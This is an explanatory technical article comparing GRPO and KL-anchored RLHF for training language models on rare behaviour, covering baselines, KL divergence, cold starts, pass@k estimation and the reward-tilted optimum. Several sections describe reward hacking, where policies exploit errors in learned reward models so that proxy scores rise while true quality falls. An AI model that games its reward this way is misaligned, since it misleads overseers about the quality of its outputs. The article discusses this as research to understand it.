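# Group-relative policy optimisation and KL-anchored RLHF when a model must learn behaviour far from its starting point

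## The two training recipes and what separates them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) both train a language model by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF took its usual form between 2019 and 2022, in work that trained language models to summarise and follow instructions. GRPO appeared in 2024 as a way to train a model on mathematics with fewer computing resources, and it has since become especially popular for reasoning tasks.

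Both recipes work most easily when the starting model already shows the desired behaviour some of the time. Behaviour it rarely or never shows is harder to train, such as solving a kind of problem it always gets wrong or using a format it never produces. How well a recipe handles this depends on details that people tend to group together under the two names, so it helps to consider them separately.

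### Policies, rewards and advantages

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) after the text so far. The probability of a whole response to a given prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a *policy* picks actions with certain probabilities. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated a language model as a policy and its response as the action. The *reward* is a single number for how good the response was.

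A person's opinion and a unit test are not differentiable, so the model learns by trial and error. It generates some responses, each response receives a reward, and a *policy gradient* step updates the model's parameters. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, splits that step into two factors. The first is the direction in which to change the parameters to make a given response more probable, and the second is a number for how good that response was. A positive number raises the response's probability, a negative one lowers it, and a larger magnitude produces a larger change.

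The raw reward is a poor choice for that number. Suppose the responses to an easy prompt all earn between 8 and 10. Then all of them get pushed up, even the 8, and the differences between them only show after many samples. The standard fix is to subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the reward to expect on that prompt. The result is called the *advantage*. With a baseline of 9, the 8 has an advantage of −1 and becomes less likely. As long as the baseline doesn't depend on which response the model wrote, subtracting it reduces noise without changing the average update.

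Rare behaviour is hard to learn mostly because this update acts only on responses the model has sampled. If a response is never sampled, the update doesn't directly reinforce it, however high its reward would have been. The response can still become more likely as a side effect of updates on other responses, since the same parameters produce them all.

### Measuring drift with KL divergence

The *KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, averaged over responses drawn from the first. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

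Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, an ordinary one that the starting model gives 99% of the time and an unusual one that it gives 1% of the time. After training, the policy gives each half the time. The KL divergence of the policy from the starting model is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01), which is −0.342 + 1.956, or about 1.61 nats. If the policy gives the unusual response 90% of the time, the divergence rises to 3.82 nats. Nearly all of the divergence comes from the response that the starting model rarely gave.

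The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. RLHF and GRPO both use the policy's divergence from the starting model, which averages over the policy's responses. Averaging over the starting model's responses instead gives only 0.64 nats for the fifty-fifty policy, because the starting model rarely produces the response on which the two models disagree most.

### RLHF: a reward model, a critic and an anchor

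*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the classical three-step pipeline, which OpenAI used to make its InstructGPT models from GPT-3. First, human contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by supervised learning, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine model responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, to give preferred responses higher scores. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy by reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model's scores instead of human labels.

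The quantity that this last step tries to raise is

$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π_θ is the policy and θ its parameters. D is the set of prompts, x is a prompt from it, y is a response that the policy writes to x, and 𝔼 means the average over both. The reward model, with parameters φ of its own, supplies the score r_φ(x,y). The *reference model* π_ref is a frozen copy of the supervised model from the first step. Averaged over the policy's responses, the logarithm is exactly the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, so β is the price of drift, in units of reward per nat. This penalty is the *KL anchor*. (InstructGPT's main version added one more term, to keep up its performance on ordinary pretraining text.)

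The KL anchor exists because a reward model, fitted to a limited number of comparisons, only estimates what people prefer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) tested how far a policy can be optimised against such an estimate by training policies against the same reward model at a range of values of β and asking people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. According to the paper, the anchor keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, and it keeps the responses varied. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep story continuations coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only style.

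All three projects optimised their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO adds two more components in this setting. The first is a *critic*, a network that predicts the reward still to come from any point in a response, and its prediction serves as the baseline. InstructGPT's critic started from the reward model's parameters.

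The second component is *clipping*. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so PPO takes several steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy differs slightly from the one that produced the responses. Clipping uses the ratio between the probability of each action (for a language model, each token) under the current policy and its probability under the policy that produced it. Once that ratio has moved more than ε away from 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

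### GRPO: a group in place of the critic

A critic is costly. It is typically another model of about the policy's size, and in language tasks the reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes an accurate prediction at every earlier token hard to learn. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. GRPO samples a *group* of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. Its objective is

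$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]\Big)\right]$$

The advantage A_i of response i is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability of the response's t-th token under the current policy, divided by its probability under the *sampling policy*, the recent version of the policy that generated the group. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, and min takes the smaller of two products, A_i times the unclipped ratio and A_i times the clipped ratio. The two sums average over the |y_i| tokens of each response and over the G responses in the group, and 𝔼 averages over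 prompts and the groups sampled for them. The last term is a KL anchor to a reference model, weighted by β as before and estimated token by token.

If one response in a group of four is correct, with reward 1, and the other three are wrong, with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct response then gets an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage, whereas a critic can assign different values to a promising opening and to the mistake that makes the answer wrong.

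The two methods are more alike than their formulas look. The first formula is an objective, which PPO optimises using the same kind of clipped expression that appears in the second. The methods differ in where they apply the KL penalty. RLHF with PPO subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages, while GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone and subtracts the penalty directly from the objective.

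The two recipes overlap, because GRPO as first published was also KL-anchored. Shao and colleagues set the KL coefficient, β, to 0.04, sampled 64 responses per question and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) used a β of 0.05 in a conventional PPO pipeline. The two values aren't strictly comparable, since β weighs drift against reward and GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

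### Three separate choices

Comparisons of GRPO and RLHF usually combine three choices. The first is whether the baseline comes from a critic or a group. The second is whether the reward comes from a learned reward model or is a *verifiable reward*, which a program computes by checking an answer or running unit tests. The third is how strongly, if at all, training anchors the policy. The popular image of GRPO comes largely from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which kept the 2024 group baseline but changed the reward source and the anchoring.

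| System | Baseline | Reward | KL anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Critic | Learned from human rankings | To the supervised model |
| DeepSeekMath (2024) | Group mean | Learned reward model | β = 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | Group mean | Checks on answer and format | β = 0.001, reference replaced every 400 steps |

The columns of this table are mathematically independent of one another. As Lambert points out in *Lecture 3* of a course on the subject, the same policy gradient algorithms run on either kind of reward. In practice, though, the reward and the anchor tend to change together. A policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model, so RLHF needs the anchor. An answer check leaves less to exploit, and many reasoning projects switch the penalty off. A milder form of this pattern appears within RLHF. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, runs with 70-billion-parameter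 reward models did better with β lowered to 0.0325, while runs with smaller reward models gained nothing from a reduction. How loose the anchor can be seems to depend on how far one trusts the reward, and not on the baseline.

Even specialists can confuse these choices. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a KL coefficient and a schedule for renewing the reference model, so its training used a weak anchor that moves. Lambert's slides, however, give DeepSeek-R1 as an example of training that drops the reference model altogether.

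"Strong" and "weak" also need care, because β penalises drift but does not limit it. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, so for some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence.

### The reference model and the sampling policy

Both recipes compare the policy with two earlier versions of itself, and papers sometimes call either one "the old policy". The reference model normally stays frozen from the start of reinforcement learning, and the KL anchor measures drift from it. The sampling policy is the version that generated the current batch, so it changes with every batch. Clipping is based on how far the policy has moved from this version.

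A policy can stay close to the sampling policy in every round and still move far from the reference model. Suppose the unusual response from the earlier example, which starts at a probability of 1%, is a single token, and that clipping with ε = 0.2 limits each round of training to a 20% relative gain. (Real clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so a step can overshoot.) The probability is 1.2% after one round, 1.44% after two, and more than 50% after 22, when the policy is more than 1.6 nats from the reference model. Staying close to the reference model doesn't keep a policy close to the sampling policy either. A policy that jumped from 50/50 straight back to 99/1 would match the reference model exactly but be far from the policy that sampled the batch.

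The term "PPO with a KL penalty" adds to the confusion because its meaning changed between 2017 and the RLHF papers that followed. Schulman and colleagues tried a KL penalty in 2017 as an alternative to clipping, and it performed somewhat worse, with a best average score of 0.74 on the robotics tasks. Their penalty measured the distance from the sampling policy, so it slowed the policy's steps but, unlike the later RLHF penalty, did not tie the policy to a fixed point.

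Clipping can also appear in the formula without affecting training. Shao and colleagues made a single update after each round of sampling, so the current policy and the sampling policy were the same model when the update was computed. Every ratio was therefore 1, clipping never applied, and only the KL anchor restrained the policy.

### Two meanings of "cold start"

The phrase "cold start" is common in this literature and refers to both a problem and its remedy. *GanitLLM* (2026), on mathematical reasoning in Bengali, defines the cold-start problem in GRPO as the case where no response in a group is correct, so the gradient is zero. *S-GRPO* (2026) uses the term the same way for models that handle images and text, where strict checkers can give every response in a group zero reward.

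Other papers use "cold start" to mean the supervised training that comes before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* calls the thousands of example responses that prepared its main model for reinforcement learning "cold-start data". *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) surveys "cold-start choices" and finds that half of the papers it tabulates skip the cold start, meaning the supervised stage. *InftyThink+* (2026) labels a baseline "without cold start", although the model in that run starts cold in the other sense, hardly able to produce the required format.

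*A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) uses "cold start" in a third sense, describing DeepSeek-R1-Zero as taking a "cold-start approach" because it had no supervised stage. Yet that model began with an average accuracy of 15.6% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition, so it had plenty of successes to learn from.

Here, *cold start* means that reinforcement learning begins with a success rate at or near zero, and *cold-start data* means the demonstrations that may fix this. A model can train without cold-start data and still begin with a success rate well enough above zero to avoid a cold start, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did.

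### When the wanted behaviour is rare

If every response in a group fails, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards contribute no gradient. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a prompt with no correct attempt also contributes no gradient under REINFORCE (the simplest policy gradient method), RLOO (which uses the average reward of the *other* responses as its baseline), or the paper's own method, which gives hard prompts extra weight. A critic doesn't help, because a critic trained only on failures learns to predict failure, and any advantages that result from its errors carry no information about how to succeed. If there is a KL anchor, it still acts, but it can only pull the policy back towards the reference model.

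*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports this problem in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on a path-finding puzzle. A GRPO variant and three more elaborate methods that address sparse rewards all learned an easy version, which the starting model solved about 20% of the time. All four failed on a hard version that the starting model never solved. Adding suitable easier puzzles to the training data let the model learn the hard version without any change to the algorithm. This is one small model on one artificial task, but the result fits the arithmetic, since changing how a method computes advantages doesn't help if there are no successes to compare.

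The KL anchor creates a different difficulty once successes appear. The exact solution to the anchored objective reweights the reference model's responses by their reward, so a response that the reference model almost never gives needs a large reward, or a small β, to become common. The choice of reward matters at both stages because it determines what counts as a success and how safely one can loosen the anchor afterwards.

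Which of these parts matters depends a good deal on how rare the wanted behaviour is at the start. The best-known GRPO results started from models that already succeeded fairly often, at 46.8% on MATH for DeepSeekMath and 15.6% on AIME for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. At rates like those, the baseline and the anchor are well worth tuning. When only one attempt in a hundred thousand succeeds, most groups contain no successes, and tuning either setting has little effect.

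## Measuring how far the wanted behaviour is from the starting model

A behaviour can be far from the starting model because the model almost never produces it, or because producing it reliably would take a large change in the model's probabilities. Rarity measures the first kind of distance and KL divergence measures the second. The two often give different results, so estimating both before training is useful.

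### Estimating the starting success rate

For a task with a reward of 0 or 1, the *starting success rate*, p0, is the probability that one attempt by the starting model earns a reward of 1 on a given prompt. A pilot can estimate p0 as the fraction of n sampled responses that pass the checker.

The pilot should use the same prompt wording, sampling settings, length limit and checker as the training run, because p0 depends on all of them. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested models on puzzles that included prime factorisation, where the checker accepted only factors joined by multiplication signs. Their starting model often wrote repeated factors as powers, so they converted its answers before scoring them to avoid marking correct factorisations as wrong.

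The relative error of the estimate is roughly one over the square root of the number of successes, so ten successes give p0 to within about a third. A pilot may also find no successes at all. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p0)^n, and setting this to 5% gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

$$p_0 \le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

No number of failures can show that p0 is zero. Sixteen failures show only that it is below about 17%. Wu and colleagues give the example of 8,192 failures, which put it below 0.037%, or about one in 2,700.

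The running example is a task with a reward of 0 or 1 and p0 = 0.001, which GRPO trains in groups of 16. The first success takes 1,000 attempts on average, and a pilot of 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding none. About 98.4% of groups contain no success, so it takes 63 groups on average to get one with rewards that differ.

### Pass@k

The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called *pass@k*. For one prompt and independent attempts,

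$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p_0)^k$$

In the running example, pass@16 is 1.6% and pass@1,000 is 63%. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 attempts.

Benchmarks usually average pass@k over many prompts, as *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) does, and the formula does not hold for that average. On a set of leg-counting puzzles, Wu and colleagues' starting model scored 4% with one attempt and 40% with 1,024. If every puzzle had a success rate of 4%, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Most of the puzzles must have had success rates far below 4%, so a pilot should record successes for each prompt.

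Putting an estimated p0 into the formula also gives answers that are too low on average. With 1,000 attempts in the running example, the estimate of pass@1,000 averages about 47%, against a true value of 63%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) instead uses a standard estimator without this bias. If c of the n attempts succeeded, it computes the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one success:

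$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This works only for k up to n. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that pooled success counts from n attempts per prompt do not, in general, determine pass@k for any larger k, however many prompts there are. They used public data with 10,000 attempts per problem to work out what could be inferred from only 16. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate at k = 1,000 compatible with the 16-attempt counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A common cause is prompts with success rates between about 1/k and 1/n, which the model rarely solves in n attempts but which affect pass@k considerably. A p0 of 0.001 falls in this range if the pilot makes 16 attempts and the training run makes several thousand.

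### The least KL that success can cost

Rarity also puts a floor under the KL divergence. Suppose training raises the success rate on a prompt from p0 to p, and the reference model is the starting model. One can divide all possible responses into successes and failures, and split the policy's divergence from the reference accordingly:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\text{KL}\big(\text{Bern}(p)\|\text{Bern}(p_0)\big)+p\,\text{KL}(\pi^+\|\pi^+_{\text{ref}})+(1-p)\,\text{KL}(\pi^-\|\pi^-_{\text{ref}})$$

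Bern(p) is the Bernoulli distribution, here with success probability p and failure probability 1 − p. The superscripts + and − denote the distributions among only successful and only failed responses, respectively. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives this split for the divergence in the opposite direction, and the same algebra works in this one.

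The last two terms cannot be negative, so the first is a lower bound:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\; p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

In the running example, reaching p = 0.9 requires a KL divergence from the starting model of at least 0.9 × ln(900) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999), or about 5.9 nats. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that this bound never exceeds −ln p0 (6.9 nats here), even for a policy that always succeeds.

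For a given success rate, the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the reference model keeps the relative probabilities of successful responses unchanged, and does the same for failures. In the example, it makes every successful response 900 times as likely and every failure about a tenth as likely. Suppose the reference model succeeds by one method with probability 0.0009 and by another with probability 0.0001. The lowest-divergence policy with a 90% success rate succeeds by the first method 81% of the time and by the second 9% of the time. A policy that reaches 90% by the second method alone has a KL divergence of 8.0 nats, which is 2.1 nats higher.

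A trained network may not be able to reach the minimum. Dymetman illustrates this with three-token sequences that succeed when the first and last tokens match. A policy that conditions each token only on the previous one cannot use the first token when choosing the last, so it cannot reproduce the reference model's distribution over successful sequences.

### Per-token and per-response KL

Papers report KL divergence both per response and per token, and the numbers can differ by a factor of a thousand or more. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the relation between them. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses that the policy writes:

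$$\text{KL}_{\text{response}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here y_{<t} means the tokens before position t. An average of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 100 nats over 2,000 tokens.

The original GRPO objective penalises the per-token average, while the RLHF objective penalises the total. If responses in the running example are 1,000 tokens long, the minimum of 5.9 nats averages only 0.0059 nats per token. Values of β are therefore not directly comparable between the two objectives.

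### Why rarity and KL come apart

Imagine a style that affects every token of a 1,000-token response. At each position the reference model picks a word in that style half the time, and the trained policy does so 90% of the time. Each position costs 0.37 nats, and the whole response costs 368. Yet the style is easy to find. Ordinary responses contain about 500 such words, some more and some fewer, so a reward that counts them can tell responses apart from the very first group. (If the reward were 1 only for responses with at least 900 such words, p0 would be practically zero.)

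Some changes that show up throughout a response add much less KL divergence. Suppose the starting model answers in French 10% of the time, and training makes it always do so. Once the first few words are French, the reference model would also continue in French, so the later tokens add almost nothing. The total can be as low as 2.3 nats. The total is large when the reference model still favours its old behaviour at each new token.

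A single rare decision is the opposite case. If solving a problem depends on one unusual step, and the rest follows easily, the KL cost grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. The number of attempts needed grows with the rarity itself:

| p0 | Average attempts to first success | Least KL to reach p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.8 nats |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 5.9 nats |
| One in a million | 1 million | 12.1 nats |
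| One in 10 billion | 10 billion | 20.4 nats |

The last of these behaviours costs far less KL than the 368-nat style, but a training run would probably never sample it.

Measurements suggest that reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards mostly changes a limited number of decisions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, one with GRPO and the other with DAPO, a GRPO variant with looser clipping and no KL anchor. More than 98% of token positions barely changed under GRPO, and more than 83% under DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. In a further experiment, the base model wrote solutions to AIME 2024 problems, with the GRPO-trained model supplying the token wherever the two disagreed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per response, less than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to the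 trained model's 25%.

Some of the important decisions come very early in a response. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), trained and base models diverged most at the start of the response, and the divergence then fell sharply. With a suitable cue at the start of its response, the Qwen3-14B base model was almost as accurate as the version trained with reinforcement learning.

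The base model's uncertainty also helps predict where these decisions lie. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tried to identify the 10% of positions with the largest KL divergence using only the base model's confidence. The best score was 0.98, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. However, locating a decision does not determine which option the model should choose. All of this evidence comes from models that could already solve some of the problems, so it may not describe what a model must change when it starts with no successes.

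### What "outside the support" means

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a softmax, which turns any finite scores into positive probabilities. As Wu and colleagues point out, every finite response that the generation rules permit therefore has some probability. A behaviour that a model never shows is thus almost always within its support, though it is commonly described as outside it.

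Those rules can set a token's probability to exactly zero. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach a set share of the probability, such as 95%, and discards the rest. A token with a probability of 1% may then never appear, but sampling from the full distribution restores its 1% chance.

A positive probability can still be too small to matter. If a behaviour requires 20 unusual decisions in a row, each with a probability of 1%, p0 is 10⁻⁴⁰, and a run that samples ten million responses has almost no chance of finding it. Wu and colleagues call such responses "effectively invisible". They define access relative to a threshold, because n samples rarely include a success when the success rate is far below 1/n. A larger sampling budget can therefore bring a behaviour within reach. Training can also raise the probability before the first success, as happened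 when Prakash and Buvanesh added easier puzzles.

There is not yet a good way to measure p0 when it is too small to estimate by sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones and multiplies the conditional probabilities. They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers by estimating the probability that a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. It is not yet known whether the method could estimate the probability of a long, correct answer to a fixed prompt.

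The starting model's probability for a known correct response is easy to compute, but it can be far below p0, which is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses. Wu and colleagues computed this probability for Claude Sonnet 4's solutions to AIME 2024 problems. The solutions' average negative log-probability under the starting model was about 0.53 nats per token on problems that the starting model could solve and its trained version could not, and 2.17 on problems that neither could solve. Only a handful of problems fell into these two groups, so the gap is suggestive at best. Even at 0.53 nats per token, a 1,000-token solution has a probability of only about e⁻⁵³⁰. The starting model can still solve these problems because it can produce any of a huge number of correct responses.

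### Estimating difficulty before spending attempts

A pilot of 1,000 attempts on each of 10,000 training prompts would need ten million responses. Several methods from 2026 try to predict the success rates with less compute.

In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) used a smaller model to make their first estimates of a larger model's success rate on each prompt. They wanted to avoid *silent groups*, in which every response earns the same reward. A group of G responses to a prompt with success rate p is silent with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. Before training a 7-billion-parameter model, they had a 3-billion-parameter model answer each of 250 mathematics problems 16 times. They counted the smaller model's success rate on each problem as about four observations of the larger model, then chose the prompts most likely to produce both successes and failures. They updated the estimates with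 results from training.

Over 16 runs per method, this produced 55% fewer silent groups in the first ten steps than the same procedure with no prior information. The difference in final accuracy was too small to measure reliably. Combined with DAPO, which discards silent groups and samples replacements, the method cut the number of generated responses from 8,256 to 7,381 with the same average accuracy. That saves about 875 responses per run, but preparing the estimates takes 4,000 responses from the smaller model. If the compute per response is proportional to model size, two runs on the same prompts would save roughly as much compute as the preparation used.

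Other methods use the model's internal activations. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear predictors on a model's activations just before it began to answer. The predictions had rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 with actual success rates. For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as reasoning effort went from low to high. The same activations predicted human difficulty ratings much better, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, so those ratings are a doubtful substitute for p0. Training the predictors also required up to 50 attempts per prompt.

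Most of the alternatives use attempts by the model being trained. One baseline in *DARE* (2026) samples a small reference set of prompts at each step and predicts the others from their similarity to it. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, fit a statistical model to recent results and use its predictions to divide attempts among prompts. Such estimates can go out of date as the policy changes, a problem that *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) raises for methods that treat each prompt separately.

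None of this helps much with very rare behaviour. In the experiment by Sha and colleagues, the smaller model failed all 16 attempts on 99 of the 250 problems. Eight of those 99 were among the 76 problems most useful for training the larger model. For the rest, we can't tell from 16 failures by a different model whether the larger model's success rate is one in a hundred or one in a million. The selection rule also puts prompts with very low success rates near the bottom of the list, since at p = 0.001 a group of eight has a 0.8% chance of containing a success. This saves computation when there are plenty of other prompts to learn from, but if the rare behaviour is the goal, it steers training away from it.

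## Anchoring to a reference model: what the KL penalty allows and blocks

The exact solution to the KL-anchored objective shows that a typical β barely limits the ideal policy. It is still natural to suspect the anchor when a model fails to learn a rare behaviour, because it penalises every nat of drift from the reference model.

### The best policy for a given β

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is

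$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Now take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and renormalise:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in the objective makes the reference model cancel, leaving

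$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. So π\* is the one best policy, as Dymetman proves. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference". Training with a KL anchor amounts to moving the policy towards this distribution.

If one response earns a reward one unit higher than another, the tilt multiplies their relative probability by exp(1/β). That factor is about 150 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. With a reward of 0 or 1, every success gets this factor and every failure keeps its weight, so the best success rate is

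$$p^*=\frac{p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-p_0+p_0\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

On the log-odds scale, the anchored optimum is just the starting point plus 1/β:

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}=\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\frac{1}{\beta}$$

Success and failure are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, which happens at

$$\beta=\frac{1}{\ln\big((1-p_0)/p_0\big)}$$

In the running example, where p0 is 0.001, the half-way point is a β of about 0.145. At β = 0.2 the best policy succeeds only 13% of the time, and at β = 0.1 it succeeds 96% of the time. The half-way point moves slowly as the behaviour gets rarer. It is 0.072 for a behaviour with a starting success rate of one in a million and 0.043 for one in ten billion. A β of 0.04, the value in DeepSeekMath, would still allow an 88% success rate on the one-in-ten-billion behaviour. (The comparison is rough, because GRPO rescales its rewards.)

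A small β therefore hardly limits the ideal solution for a rare behaviour. If training still fails, I would look for the cause in the sampling, the response length or the way the code applies the penalty.

 

Sampling is the most basic of these obstacles, since no value of β helps a run that never samples a success. The KL penalty has no effect at the start of training, because the policy and the reference model are still identical.

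Long responses are a problem because the penalty applies to their total divergence. If the reward is at most 1, a policy that diverges by more than 1/β nats scores worse than the untrained reference model. At β = 0.1, the limit is 10 nats for the whole response. The rare decision from the running example is within this limit, since it needs 5.9 nats to reach 90% success. The style needs 368 nats, which would require a β below about 0.0027. Training a real network also changes many probabilities that don't need to change. At β = 0.1, incidental drift of 0.05 nats per token over 2,000 tokens produces a penalty ten times the reward for a success.

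### Why a learned reward needs an anchor

The tilt works the same way whether the reward is correct or mistaken. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives full marks to a kind of bad response that the reference model produces once in a thousand attempts. At β = 0.1, the best policy weights that kind of response by the same factor of 22,000. The KL penalty depends on how rare a behaviour is under the reference model, not on how good it is, so a β small enough to allow a rare good behaviour also allows an equally rare exploit.

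This matters because reward models become less reliable as the policy moves away from the text they were trained on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect on GPT-3-generation models. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a policy against each proxy with no KL penalty.

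The proxy's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for fitted constants, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

for reinforcement learning. The peak comes at d = exp(a/b − 1), after which further optimisation does harm. Larger proxies had a smaller b and so a later peak. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the curve was d(a − bd), with different constants. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

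More training data for the reward model also helps. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies in the 2022 experiments did barely better than chance. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) add the amount of preference data to the scaling law. Using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, they report that their law explains 97% to 99% of the variation.

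Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did not improve the trade-off between drift and quality. At any given KL divergence, runs with and without the penalty had about the same gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, with much the same effect as stopping the run sooner. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is a convenient way to limit drift, but people who can check quality independently could get the same protection by choosing when to stop.

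In *(N, K)-Puzzle*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a 124-million-parameter model to combine N numbers by arithmetic to reach a target K, as in the card game 24. After training on supervised examples, the model solved 43.5% of new puzzles of familiar types and 8.8% of puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of N and K. They then ran PPO with β set to 0, once with an exact checker as the reward and once with a reward model trained on the checker's outputs.

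With the checker, accuracy rose throughout training on both kinds of puzzle. With the reward model, it rose for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level, as the policy began to write responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. A KL penalty did not solve the problem, because a strong penalty stopped the policy from learning and a weak one did not prevent the decline.

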